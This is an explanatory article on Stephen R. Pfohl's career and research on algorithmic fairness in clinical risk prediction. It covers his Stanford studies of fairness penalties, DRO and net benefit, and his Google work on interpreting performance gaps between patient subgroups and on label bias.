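# Stephen R. Pfohl: career and research from Stanford biomedical informatics to Google Research

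## Career, collaborators and the fairness terms his work uses

Stephen R. Pfohl is a machine learning researcher at Google Research. He studies how to build and test medical prediction models, and more recently medical language models, so that they do not widen health inequity, meaning unfair and avoidable differences in health between groups. As a doctoral student at Stanford, he ran large comparisons of fairness methods on patient records. At Google, he has worked on how to compare a model's performance across groups of patients and how to find bias in language models' answers to medical questions.

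### From Georgia Tech to Stanford

Before he studied fairness, Pfohl worked on predicting survival in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control muscles, in Cassie Mitchell's laboratory at Georgia Tech. Some people with ALS die within a year of their first symptoms and others live for more than ten, which makes it hard to plan care and to tell from a clinical trial whether a drug works. In *Unraveling the Complexity of Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis Survival Prediction* (2018), Pfohl, Kim and colleagues investigated which routine clinical measurements predict how long a patient has left, and whether the best predictors change as death approaches.

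The researchers started with 8,028 visits by 1,585 patients to the ALS clinic at Emory University Hospital in Atlanta. They kept the 801 patients who had a known date of death and at least one full set of muscle-strength scores, which left 3,918 visits. Using 38 measurements per visit, they trained random forests (models that pool the votes of many decision trees) to predict whether a patient would die within a set period, from 30 days up to five years. Measures tied to age had the most influence on the predictions. Failing breathing was associated with death in the near term, while height and weight helped identify patients who were further from death. Sex, and whether the disease began in the limbs or in the muscles of speech and swallowing, added no independent information because both varied with age.

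The standard ALS disability score was missing from two thirds of the usable visits, and the team filled gaps in the data with averages from similar records. They also left out everyone without a recorded death, which probably biased the sample towards shorter survival. Pfohl faced a similar problem in his later work on heart disease, where follow-up for many patients ended before ten years. There he gave extra weight to patients who had complete follow-up despite having been likely to drop out.

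The ALS paper, which appeared on June 14, 2018, lists a Stanford affiliation for Pfohl alongside the Georgia one. He earned his PhD at Stanford in biomedical informatics, the study of how to use medical and biological data. His supervisor was Nigam Shah, who is also chief data scientist of Stanford's hospital system, and Sharad Goel, Tina Hernandez-Boussard and James Zou sat on the committee, according to the library record of his dissertation, *Recommendations for algorithmic fairness assessments of predictive models in healthcare* (2021). He defended it on November 12, 2021. The dissertation draws on six papers, the earliest two from 2019. Its main finding is that adding fairness terms to a model's training typically did not benefit any of the patient groups he studied.

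### An internship, then a post at Google

Pfohl began working with Google before he finished his PhD. According to a footnote on the first page of Pfohl, Dai and Heller (2019), *Federated and Differentially Private Learning for Electronic Health Records*, he did the work as an intern at Google Health, where his co-authors Andrew Dai and Katherine Heller worked. The paper combines federated learning with differential privacy. In federated learning, each hospital trains a model on its own records and sends only the model's weights to a central server, which averages them. Differential privacy adds random noise during training, which limits how much anyone could learn from the finished model about whether a particular patient's record was in the data.

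The three tested the combination on 65,509 admissions to 31 American hospitals, predicting death in hospital and stays of more than seven days. Without the noise, federated learning beat a hospital's local model by a statistically significant margin at 12 of the 31 hospitals for long stays, but at only five for deaths. When all the records were in one place, the team could guarantee that one patient's record would change the probability of any given training result by a factor of no more than about 2.7, apart from a very small allowance for failure. This privacy guarantee reduced accuracy modestly. The score for predicting deaths fell from 0.876 to 0.832, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking of patients. When the records were spread across hospitals, the private models often did poorly on both accuracy and privacy. This result is discouraging because hospitals would most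 want the method in that setting, though the team thought better tuning might help.

Pfohl joined Google Research between mid-November 2021 and December 2022. The slides for his defense still describe him as a PhD candidate. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) gave a Stanford address for him in March 2022, but this is weak evidence of where he was working, since papers often keep the affiliation under which an author did the research. By December 2022, two preprints listed him under Google Research, including *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2022). The alumni list in the Stanford Department of Biomedical Data Science's *Darlene Vian Fund for Student Support Newsletter* includes him among the 2021 PhDs as a research scientist at Google, but gives no starting date.

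Pfohl describes himself on his website as a senior research scientist at Google Research. Google Research, in its profile of him, calls him a research scientist in Responsible AI, on the Context in AI Research team. Most of his applications are medical, but his research group works on responsible AI in general.

### Collaborators

Almost all of this is team research, and the teams fall roughly into three circles.

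Pfohl's Stanford collaborations centered on Shah. Agata Foryciarz, then a doctoral student in computer science, worked with Pfohl on several of the dissertation papers and led one, a study of heart-risk prediction under clinical guidelines. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, later reported on that study for a general audience. Yizhe Xu joined them for two papers on how to train and evaluate fair models. Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT co-wrote one of those two, on improving a model's results for the group for which it performs worst, as well as the chest X-ray study. In September 2022, after Pfohl's PhD, he, Foryciarz and Shah presented their findings to policymakers in Stanford HAI's *Promoting Algorithmic Fairness in Clinical Risk Prediction*.

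At Google his most frequent co-authors on statistical questions have been Alexander D'Amour, Sanmi Koyejo, who also holds a Stanford affiliation, Chirag Nagpal and Heller, whom he knew from the internship. Alabdulmohsin, D'Amour, Koyejo and others studied models trained at one hospital and moved to another where the mix of patients differs in some unrecorded way, such as income. They proved that, under stated assumptions, extra information from the first hospital alone, such as doctors' summaries and the region where each patient lives, is enough to work out the best predictor for the second, given unlabeled records from there. D'Amour, Heller, Koyejo and Nagpal all co-authored *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), which uses causal reasoning to interpret differences in performance between patient groups. Nagpal, D'Amour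 and Heller also worked with him on a 2023 workshop paper about training language models, for which ML Anthology's *Pfohl, Stephen Robert* lists Jacob Eisenstein as first author.

Pfohl worked with Heather Cole-Lewis, Karan Singhal and Ivor Horn on medical language models. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi et al., 2022) introduced Med-PaLM, Google's medical question-answering model. Singhal was the paper's first author, and Cole-Lewis and Pfohl were among its roughly thirty authors. Pfohl and Cole-Lewis were then the first two authors on a 2024 *Nature Medicine* paper about finding equity-related harms in such models' answers, and Horn and Singhal were the last two.

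He has also joined larger projects with other collaborators. His publications listed by Google Research include an international consensus statement on diversity in health datasets (2025) and a short article in *Nature Health* (2026) on race and ethnicity in clinical algorithms. The article argues that removing race from such algorithms is feasible but requires carefully evaluating the change and working to reduce the underlying disparities.

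### The fairness terms

The main example in Pfohl's dissertation illustrates most of the terms his work uses. It is the decision whether to prescribe a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, to someone aged 40 to 75 who has never had cardiovascular disease. A model uses the patient's records to produce a *risk score*, an estimate of the probability that the patient will have a given outcome. Here the outcome is a heart attack, a stroke or death from coronary heart disease within ten years. If a woman has a score of 10%, the model estimates that she has a one in ten chance of such an event in that period.

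The *treatment threshold* is the score at which the doctor acts. At a threshold of 7.5%, one of the values Pfohl examined, this woman would be a candidate for a statin and a man with a score of 5% would not. The right threshold depends on how well the drug works, its harms, its cost and patients' preferences.

A *subgroup* is a set of patients defined by an attribute such as sex, age, or race and ethnicity. In the statin example, all the women are a subgroup.

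*Calibration* is agreement between predicted and observed risk. If the model is well calibrated, about 10 of every 100 patients with a score of 10% go on to have a heart attack, a stroke or a fatal coronary event. Poor calibration in one subgroup directly harms patient care. Suppose the model scores men accurately but gives women scores that are half their true risk. A woman then reaches the 7.5% threshold only when her true risk is 15%, so women with a true risk between 7.5% and 15% go untreated while men at the same risk receive the drug. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* treats such differences in calibration as a significant source of disparity for the same reason.

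*Sufficiency* is the condition that patients with the same risk score have the same observed risk whatever their subgroup. It is easy to confuse with calibration, but a model can have one without the other. If 15% of the women and 15% of the men with a score of 10% go on to have an event, the model is badly calibrated at that score. It still satisfies sufficiency there, because the observed risk is the same for both sexes. A doctor can correct for a shared error like this by moving a single threshold for everyone.

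Error rates are calculated separately for patients who had the outcome and patients who did not. The *true positive rate* is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model scored above the threshold. If 100 patients have heart attacks and 80 of them had scores high enough for a statin, the rate is 80%. The *false positive rate* is the same share among patients without the outcome, so if 300 of 1,000 patients who stayed well had scores that high, it is 30%. *Equalized odds* requires both rates to be equal across subgroups. Men and women who are going to have heart attacks would then be equally likely to qualify for a statin, and so would men and women who are not.

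Zhang and colleagues note that when an outcome is more common in one subgroup than in another, an imperfect model cannot be calibrated within every subgroup and also satisfy the version of equalized odds that applies to the scores themselves. An invented example shows how this conflict arises at a threshold. A model gives every patient in two subgroups of 1,000 a score of either 5% or 20%, and it is perfectly calibrated in both subgroups. The threshold for treatment is 7.5%, so everyone with a score of 20% qualifies.

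| | Patients scored 5% | Patients scored 20% | Patients with the outcome | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup A | 800 | 200 | 40 + 40 = 80 | 40 of 80 (50%) | 160 of 920 (17%) |
| Subgroup B | 400 | 600 | 20 + 120 = 140 | 120 of 140 (86%) | 480 of 860 (56%) |

Every score in the table is accurate and means the same thing in both subgroups, but the error rates are still far apart. More of subgroup B's patients are at high risk, so more of them lie above the threshold, both among those who fall ill and among those who do not. A gap in error rates therefore does not show whether a model is defective. Pfohl argues that one has to find out what causes the gap. The possible causes he lists include biased measurement of the outcome, a model that fits one subgroup worse, and real differences in health produced by structural racism or poor living conditions.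 *Survival After Radical Cystectomy for Bladder Cancer*, a study of a survival model designed with fairness in mind, advises against criteria of the equalized-odds type where the recorded outcome may itself be biased. Such bias is a fairly small concern when the outcome is death, but a larger one when it is a diagnosis, because a diagnosis depends on who gets tested.

*Disaggregated evaluation* means measuring a model's performance separately for each subgroup. Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, describe it as conceptually simple but full of design choices that affect the result, including the choice of measure. For example, Zhang and colleagues evaluated a model that decides whether a chest X-ray is free of disease. It wrongly cleared diseased X-rays more often for Black patients than for White patients, but it also correctly cleared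 healthy X-rays more often for Black patients. They found no significant difference between the two groups in overall ranking accuracy or calibration error.

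## Stanford research: whether fairness constraints help patients

If a clinical model makes more errors for one subgroup than for another, developers can change its training to make the error rates more similar. Pfohl's dissertation examines whether this helps patients. In his defense slides, he asked, "Should model training objectives include explicit fairness constraints?" He became more skeptical of such constraints over six papers.

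### The first attempts

Pfohl, Coulet and colleagues (2018), in *Creating Fair Models of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk*, trained a neural network on the records of 250,509 Stanford patients to predict heart attacks, strokes and deaths from coronary heart disease. To bring the model closer to equalized odds, they added a second network that predicted each patient's race, gender or age group from the patient's risk score and actual outcome. They trained the first network to produce scores that predicted the outcome well but made the second network's predictions inaccurate. When the second network does no better than chance, patients with the same outcome have similar scores whatever their subgroup.

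The scores became more alike, but the model ranked patients less well. The team measured ranking by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome gets a higher score than one who does not. AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.742 when they trained for equality by race, to 0.743 for gender and to 0.694 for age. Training for equality by race lowered it from 0.785 to 0.740 among Black patients and left it almost unchanged among Hispanic patients. At a threshold of 7.5%, false negative rates varied much less between racial groups than before, but false positive rates varied more. The team advised caution about equalized odds because, if the data are too poor to predict well for one subgroup, the constraint lowers performance for every other subgroup to that level.

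Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*, extended equalized odds from groups to individuals. Under their criterion, a patient should get the same score they would have had as a member of another group, provided their outcome would also have been the same. Medical records don't contain these counterfactual patients, so the team trained a model to simulate them using an assumed causal graph. They tested the method on 129,633 patients hospitalized at Stanford. When they applied it to race and ethnicity, AUROC for predicting stays of a week or more fell from 0.851 to about 0.844. For predicting deaths, it fell from 0.893 to 0.80 under the strongest penalties. Nobody can check the causal assumptions against the records, so a model that meets the criterion in simulation may still be unfair in reality.

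The 2019 paper also gave a reason for wanting equalized odds. If every missed case does a patient the same amount of harm, and every false alarm does another fixed amount, then equal error rates mean that people who will fall ill fare equally well on average in every subgroup, and so do people who will stay healthy. But a doctor does not know who will fall ill and has only the score. In his later work, Pfohl examined how treatment affects patients with a given score.

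### Penalties across three databases

Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, which appeared in a journal in 2021, measured the cost of fairness penalties on a much larger scale. They trained each model to minimize

loss + λR

The loss is the model's average prediction error. R measures how far the model is from meeting a fairness criterion, and is zero when the model meets it exactly. The developer chooses λ, the weight given to fairness. Setting λ to zero gives standard training.

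R compares the scores in each subgroup with the scores in the whole population. For *demographic parity*, the comparison covers all patients, so every subgroup should have the same spread of scores even if one is sicker than another. For *equal opportunity*, it covers only patients who had the outcome. For equalized odds, the team made one comparison among patients who had the outcome and another among those who did not. They measured the gaps in two ways, by the difference in average scores and by a statistic that also picks up differences in the shape of the distributions. That made six penalties, and they tried each at ten values of λ between 0.001 and 10. They repeated this for 25 combinations of database, outcome and attribute:

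| Database | Patients | Outcomes | Attributes | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford hospitals | 198,644 | Death in hospital; stay of 7 days or more; readmission within 30 days | Race and ethnicity, sex, age | 9 |
| Optum (insurance claims) | 8,074,571 | Stay of 7 days or more; readmission within 30 days | Sex, age | 4 |
| MIMIC-III (intensive care) | 26,170 | Intensive-care stay over 3 days; over 7 days; death in intensive care; death in hospital | Race and ethnicity, sex, age | 12 |

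With standard training, the Stanford readmission model was poor at identifying which Black patients would be readmitted. Its AUROC was 0.66 for Black patients, 0.71 for White, 0.77 for Hispanic, 0.78 for Asian and 0.80 for patients recorded as "Other". Its calibration errors were small, so it was roughly right about how many Black patients would return. On average it overestimated risk by 0.7 percentage points for Black patients and by 0.2 for White patients, although 0.7 points is not trivial when only 5.8% of Black patients were readmitted.

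Penalties for equalized odds and equal opportunity did not fix this. With few exceptions, performance fell in every subgroup as λ rose, and calibration generally worsened. Sometimes the penalty failed to reduce the gap it targeted. When the team penalized differences between men and women in the readmission model, the gap in equal opportunity was larger at the highest λ than with no penalty. Demographic parity gave more mixed results. In one clear gain, the readmission model's AUROC for Black patients rose from 0.66 to 0.69 at a λ of 3.6.

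Pfohl and colleagues used a penalty, which discourages unfairness but doesn't strictly enforce the fairness criterion. They acknowledged that some other methods, which impose the criterion as a strict constraint, might lose less performance. Their comparison with the whole population also tends to understate how far the largest subgroup departs from the criterion, because that subgroup makes up so much of the population.

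### Training for the worst-served subgroup

A model can satisfy an equality criterion by getting worse for the patients it used to serve well. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is instead designed to maximize performance in the worst-served subgroup. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues tested whether DRO achieves this on medical records.

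DRO gives each subgroup a weight and alternates between two steps. First it multiplies each weight by e^(η × loss), where the loss is the model's current error in that subgroup and η controls how fast the weights change, and rescales the weights to add up to one. Then it adjusts the model to reduce the weighted error. Suppose two subgroups start with equal weights, their losses are 0.3 and 0.5, and η is 1. After one round, the weights are 0.45 and 0.55. Over many rounds, training concentrates on patients in the subgroups where the model does worst.

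In these data, however, the loss was mostly higher where the outcome was more common, so a high loss does not always mean a bad model. The team therefore tried five versions of DRO, including one that subtracts the part of the loss due to how common the outcome is and one that sets the weights by AUROC. They compared these with standard training on all patients and with three simpler alternatives: training a separate model for each subgroup, using training batches with equal numbers from each subgroup, and picking the trained model with the best result in its worst subgroup. Of the five prediction tasks, three used data from 212,140 Stanford patients, and two predicted deaths in intensive care from databases of 21,139 and 30,680 patients.

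DRO rarely beat standard training. In predicting hospital deaths at Stanford, its only gain was slightly better calibration for patients aged 75 to 90, and it made predictions worse for younger patients when patients were grouped by age. For readmission, no method improved on standard training. For deaths in intensive care, standard training was best in every subgroup. The simpler alternatives usually did better than DRO and occasionally better than standard training. For example, equal-sized batches roughly halved the calibration error for Black patients in the Stanford mortality model.

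These results are less conclusive for small subgroups. The 95% confidence interval for AUROC among the youngest Stanford patients ran from 0.64 to 0.80, so the study could easily have missed a modest improvement in that group. The team also used large datasets and flexible models, and DRO might help more where data are scarce. For a poorly served subgroup, they advised collecting data on more of its patients or finding measurements that better predict their outcomes.

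### Net benefit

AUROC and calibration do not directly show whether patients are better off. For that, Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, turned to *net benefit*, an established score for treatment rules. They presented the paper in June 2022 at FAccT, a conference on fairness in computing. A footnote records that Pfohl was by then at Google but had done the research at Stanford. In its standard form,

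net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients, TP the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives and t the treatment threshold. The last factor comes from the threshold. A doctor whose threshold is 7.5% is indifferent about treating a patient with exactly that risk, so a 7.5% chance of helping must balance a 92.5% chance of treating needlessly. One needless treatment therefore counts for 0.075/0.925, or about a twelfth, of one useful treatment.

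Equal error rates can have drawbacks, as the invented example from the previous section shows. The doctor treated every patient with a score of 20% and nobody with a score of 5%, which gave a true positive rate of 50% in subgroup A and 86% in subgroup B.

To raise A's rate to 86%, the doctor also has to treat about 71% of A's low-risk patients. If the doctor lowers B's rate to 50% instead, 250 high-risk patients go untreated. The table gives rounded figures for both options, out of 1,000 patients in each subgroup.

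| | Treated | True positives | False positives | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, treating at 7.5% | 200 | 40 | 160 | 0.027 |
| A, true positive rate raised to 86% | 771 | 69 | 703 | 0.012 |
| B, treating at 7.5% | 600 | 120 | 480 | 0.081 |
| B, true positive rate lowered to 50% | 350 | 70 | 280 | 0.047 |

Raising A's rate more than halves A's net benefit, because each extra patient treated has a 5% risk and treatment is worthwhile only above 7.5%. It also does not achieve equalized odds, because A's false positive rate is now 76% and B's is 56%.

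### The statin study

Pfohl and colleagues tested the same reasoning on the decision to prescribe statins, using insurance records of about 5.8 million Americans with no earlier statin prescription. The estimated share who would have a cardiovascular event within ten years ranged from 8.3% of Asian patients to 13.6% of Black patients, and was 25% among people with chronic kidney disease. Follow-up was incomplete for about four in five patients, so all the results depend on the weighting that corrects for this.

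The team could not observe what statins would have done for these patients, so they assumed an effect. Trials suggest that lowering LDL cholesterol by 1 mmol/L cuts risk by 22%. A moderate dose lowers LDL by about 43%, and the average level in the cohort was 3.01 mmol/L. These figures imply a 27.5% cut in risk, which the team applied to everyone. They defined net benefit as the reduction in cardiovascular events minus the harms of treatment, expressed on the same scale. At any one threshold, this is the standard formula multiplied by a constant, so models rank in the same order under both. In subgroup A of the invented example, statins for the 200 high-risk patients would prevent 11 events and do harm equivalent to about four events, for a net gain of about seven per 1,000 people.

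The team compared standard training with separate models for each subgroup, penalties on differences in AUROC or loss, DRO, and penalties for violating equalized odds. They used risk thresholds of 7.5% and 20%, which come from American guidelines. A few alternatives gave some subgroups slightly more net benefit than standard training, which somewhat overestimated risk. These gains came from better calibration at the threshold. When the team moved each model's threshold to the score where the observed risk was 7.5% or 20%, no method beat standard training for any subgroup.

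Strong equalized-odds penalties clearly did harm by pulling risk scores towards the average, so the model overestimated risk for low-risk patients and underestimated it for high-risk ones. Correcting the thresholds recovered most of the lost net benefit, but error rates then differed between subgroups at least as much as under standard training. In this study, equalizing error rates meant making less useful treatment decisions.

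### What Pfohl recommends

Pfohl advises developers to look for the best-fitting model that is calibrated for each subgroup at the thresholds doctors will use. Standard training on all the data is usually enough, though the model may need to be recalibrated separately for each subgroup. He advises against setting the threshold to reach a target error rate. Developers should still report performance by subgroup, but should not assume that a difference in true or false positive rates is a fault. He did not rule out penalties for poor calibration, which nobody had thoroughly tested.

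*Designing equitable algorithms* treats calibration as a fairness principle in its own right, and uses diabetes screening to show what can happen when a model lacks the information to achieve it. It reports that a model without race and ethnicity among its inputs would leave nearly 14% of Asian patients unscreened although they could expect to benefit. The model would also screen about 9% of White patients who could expect a net cost. Pfohl's case for standard training also depends on a model's inputs, because the model can be calibrated for each subgroup only if they carry enough information about subgroup membership. His statin models included race, ethnicity and sex as inputs.

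An outside review, *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), highlights the FAccT paper's clear advice against fairness terms in training and in favor of adjusting thresholds afterwards. The review describes that adjustment as a way to improve the finished model's fairness, measured by equalized odds. In the statin study, however, the adjustment was meant to correct miscalibration, and it undid equalized odds. In *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction*, Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues (2026) extended the emphasis on decisions to training. They developed a smooth approximation of net benefit so that a developer can train a model directly for its usefulness at a chosen threshold. Pfohl's approach uses net benefit only after training, to judge the result.

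### When the assumptions fail

The recommendations depend on two main assumptions, which Pfohl states in the abstract of his dissertation. The first is that the records measure the outcome equally well in every subgroup. If doctors miss a quarter of the heart attacks in one subgroup, a patient there with a true risk of 10% gets a score of 7.5%, and the model looks perfectly calibrated against the faulty records. A gap in error rates might be a useful warning here, but Pfohl and colleagues recommend finding out how the measurement error arises and choosing a better measure of the outcome. That is sound advice where a better measure exists, but it does little for a hospital that has only the faulty one.

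The second assumption is that everyone above the threshold can be treated. This is reasonable for a cheap pill but not for a clinic with a fixed number of places. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) proposes comparing each subgroup's net benefit before and after a model comes into use. Without a capacity limit, its conclusion is close to Pfohl's, that each subgroup should get the model that benefits it most. With a limit, the threshold has to rise above the clinically ideal one. Lowering the threshold for the subgroup that benefits least can then increase that subgroup's net benefit, but this usually reduces the total net benefit.

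Suppose there are only 500 places for the 800 high-risk patients in the invented example. A lottery would on average give 125 places to subgroup A and 375 to B, for net benefits of 0.017 and 0.051. Reserving places for all 200 of A's high-risk patients changes these figures to 0.027 and 0.041. This raises the lower figure without changing the total, because all 800 patients have the same risk. The result is an argument for group-specific rules, but it also shows a weakness in the measure. Subgroup A has the lower net benefit because fewer of its members are ill, so helping the "worst-off" subgroup here means giving priority to the healthier one.

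Subgroups may also differ in how much they benefit from treatment. If statins cut risk by only 20% in one subgroup and caused the same harm, the threshold equivalent to 7.5% would be about 10.3% for that subgroup. Pfohl's reasoning would then support different thresholds for different subgroups. Pfohl and colleagues call it a strong assumption that patients at equal risk benefit equally.

A well-calibrated model can also be a poor one. If a model gave all 1,000 patients in subgroup A a score of 8%, it would be perfectly calibrated, since 80 of them have the outcome. But the doctor would treat everyone, and net benefit would fall from 0.027 to 0.005. This is why the recommendations include a good fit in each subgroup as well as calibration. Standard training does not guarantee a good fit, as the Stanford readmission model's AUROC of 0.66 for Black patients shows.

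Pfohl's broadest reservation is that statistical comparisons of this kind, including his own, leave out why one group is sicker than another and what happens after the model makes its prediction. Pfohl and colleagues wrote that, without that context, a fairness requirement offers little more than a "veneer of neutrality". They urged developers to involve patient groups and civil society organizations from the start, and to accept that the right decision may be to use no algorithm at all. In the statin case, a well-calibrated model would recommend the drug to a larger share of Black patients than of White patients, because more of them are at high risk, but it would not address the causes of that higher risk.

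## Google research on comparing performance across patient groups

At Google, Pfohl has worked on how to tell whether a performance gap between patient groups comes from a fault in the model or from real differences between the patients, a question his Stanford work left to developers. The main paper is *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, which he and 14 co-authors published in 2025 at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. They show that performance will normally differ between subgroups even if the data are representative and the model is as good as it can be. They also give a method for checking what explains the gap.

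### Causal graphs and four kinds of shift

To describe how subgroups differ, the team uses causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows running from causes to effects. These graphs contain the patient's measurements, outcome and subgroup. A two-headed arrow represents some unrecorded influence, such as poverty, that is more common in one subgroup than in another. The team does not treat the subgroup itself as a direct cause of the measurements or the outcome.

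Measurements can be causes or effects of the outcome. Smoking and high blood pressure help cause a later heart attack, while pneumonia causes the shadow on a chest X-ray. In each case, subgroups can differ in two simple ways, shown here with invented medical examples.

| Kind of shift | What differs between subgroups | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The measurements | The risk at given measurements | One subgroup has more smokers, but smokers have the same risk of a heart attack in both |
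| Outcome shift | The risk at given measurements | The measurements | Blood pressure and cholesterol are the same in both, but one subgroup breathes dirtier air, which the records omit, and has more heart attacks |
| Label shift | How common the disease is | How the disease looks | Pneumonia is more common in one subgroup but looks the same on everyone's X-rays |
| Presentation shift | How the disease looks | How common the disease is | Eczema is equally common in both, but it is often red on light skin and purple or gray on dark skin |

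Real subgroups may differ in several of these ways at once.

### Why the best model performs unequally

The best possible model gives each patient a score equal to the true risk among patients with the same inputs. This does not guarantee equal performance across subgroups under any of the four shifts, because a performance measure is an average over patients and some patients are harder to classify than others. If 1% of patients with certain measurements fall ill, a prediction that they will stay well is right 99% of the time. If half of the patients with other measurements fall ill, no prediction based on those measurements can be right more than half the time. Accuracy will therefore be lower in a subgroup with more patients of the second kind.

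Adding subgroup membership to the model's inputs should improve its predictions under three of the four shifts. Under outcome shift, for example, membership gives some information about the missing air-quality data. The exception is covariate shift, where patients with the same measurements have the same risk regardless of subgroup.

Label shift is less obvious. Suppose a shadow appears on the X-rays of 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of patients without it. In a subgroup where 30% of patients have pneumonia, a patient with a shadow has a 77% chance of having it. In a subgroup where 10% have pneumonia, the chance is 47%. A model that uses only the X-ray has to give both patients the same score, which would be 67% if the subgroups were equal in size.

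Adding subgroup membership as an input corrects these scores but violates equalized odds. At a 50% threshold, the X-ray-only model flags 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without it in both subgroups. With membership added, the model flags nobody in the subgroup where pneumonia is rarer. Of the four settings, label shift is the only one whose causal structure ensures equalized odds, and only if the model doesn't use membership.

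Leaving subgroup membership out of a model's inputs may make little difference if the other inputs reveal it. Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*, note that some models can accurately predict race or ethnicity from chest X-rays or heart ultrasounds, although people see no sign of it in the images. When the inputs separate the subgroups this well, the best model behaves much the same with or without membership.

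### Controlled evaluation

The team's method, controlled evaluation, compares a subgroup with the whole population after making the two alike in one respect. The evaluator starts by choosing a control variable, which can be the measurements, the outcome or the risk score. Next, the evaluator weights every patient in the population by the probability that someone with that value of the control variable belongs to the subgroup. The last step is to calculate

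difference = performance in the subgroup − performance in the reweighted population

If the difference is close to zero, the control variable explains the gap.

In the earlier example of two subgroups with perfectly calibrated scores, the true positive rate was 50% in subgroup A. It is 73% in the two subgroups together, because 160 of the 220 patients with the outcome have a score of 20%. To control for the score, the evaluator weights each patient by the share of patients with the same score who belong to A. That share is two thirds for a score of 5% (800 of 1,200 patients) and one quarter for a score of 20% (200 of 800). The 60 patients with the outcome and a score of 5% then count as 40, and the 160 with a score of 20% also count as 40, so the reweighted true positive rate is 40 out of 80, or 50%. This equals the rate in A, so A's lower rate comes entirely from its mix of scores.

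A miscalibrated model would give a different result. Suppose 30% of A's patients with a score of 20% had the outcome. A's true positive rate would then be 60%, against 53% in the reweighted population. The remaining seven-point difference would reflect different risks at the same score in the two subgroups.

Controlling for the score therefore tests sufficiency. If the model does not use subgroup membership, controlling for the measurements tests whether patients with the same measurements have the same risk in every subgroup, as covariate shift implies. Controlling for the outcome generally explains a gap only under label shift, and only if the model does not use subgroup membership. The team advises evaluators to choose the control variable based on what they know about the causes involved, and to report the result next to the ordinary figures for each subgroup.

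The weights are probabilities, so they cannot exceed one. Some other weighting methods divide by these probabilities, which can give a few unusual patients very large weights and make the result unstable.

### Simulations and census data

The team first checked the theory on simulated data with a known causal structure. For each kind of shift, they trained models on 50,000 simulated people and tested them on another 20,000. Adding subgroup membership generally improved predictions, except under covariate shift or when the measurements already separated the subgroups. Often either the true positive rate or the share of healthy people correctly cleared rose while the other fell, but net benefit still improved along with the overall fit. Controlling for the measurements explained the performance gaps between subgroups in the cases where the theory predicted it would.

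They then used Californian records from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey for two non-medical tasks. The first was to predict whether a working adult earned more than $50,000 a year, using data on about 950,000 people. The second was to predict whether a person aged 65 or under with an income below $30,000 had public health insurance, using data on about 730,000 people. The team compared six racial and ethnic subgroups.

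For predicting income, adding race and ethnicity helped only slightly, and measurements such as education, occupation and working hours explained more of the performance gaps. For predicting public insurance, doing so improved predictions for nearly every subgroup, and the measurements generally did not explain the gaps. People with the same recorded characteristics evidently differed in their chances of having public insurance, though the test cannot show why.

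In the income task, the model without race and ethnicity as inputs violated sufficiency for the small "Other" subgroup, which had 8,910 people. Training a separate model for each subgroup reduced the violation, but adding race and ethnicity to a single model did not. The team suggests that the single model may have fitted this subgroup poorly because it had so few people.

### When the test gives false reassurance

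Under covariate shift, a model that turned the measurements into meaningless scores would still pass an evaluation that controlled for them, because it would be equally useless for similar patients in every subgroup. The theory describes the best possible model, and the team has not yet found a way to separate performance gaps between subgroups caused by poor fit from those that even the best model would have. Evaluators therefore need separate evidence that the model fits each subgroup well.

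Selection bias is harder to deal with because the evidence is missing from the data. In one simulation, the dataset included 80% of people without the outcome in each of two subgroups, but only 50% of people with the outcome in the first subgroup and 25% in the second. A true risk of 20% would then appear as 14% in the first subgroup and 7% in the second. A model that learned these figures would look well calibrated in both subgroups and pass the test, but underestimate risk in the full population, especially in the second subgroup. Something similar could happen if hospital records missed sick people who could not afford care.

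Some kinds of selection don't cause this problem. If inclusion depends only on the measurements and subgroup membership, the best model that uses both still gives correct risks in the full population. If inclusion depends only on the outcome, that model's scores are wrong but still satisfy sufficiency. An evaluator needs to know how people entered the dataset to tell which case applies.

### Label bias

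The recorded outcome may also be the wrong one. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) studies models that predict a *proxy*, a recorded stand-in for something hard to measure. Label bias occurs when the relationship between the proxy and the real target differs across subgroups.

Their example is a program that offered extra care to patients with high predicted health spending. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues had shown in 2019 that the program's model predicted spending well for both Black and White patients, but that Black patients had more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same score. Structural racism limits Black patients' access to care, so less is spent on them at the same level of need. If Black patients with four conditions cost as much as White patients with three, an accurate model of spending gives the two groups equal priority.

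Improving such a model's predictions for each subgroup can make it less fair. Separate models for Black and White patients would predict spending more accurately, and so would reproduce the unequal access more closely. Mhasawade and colleagues confirmed with synthetic insurance data that evaluating a model against a biased proxy hides unfairness measured against the real target. Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi proved in *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias* (2025) that enforcing fairness on biased labels necessarily leaves subgroups miscalibrated for the true labels.

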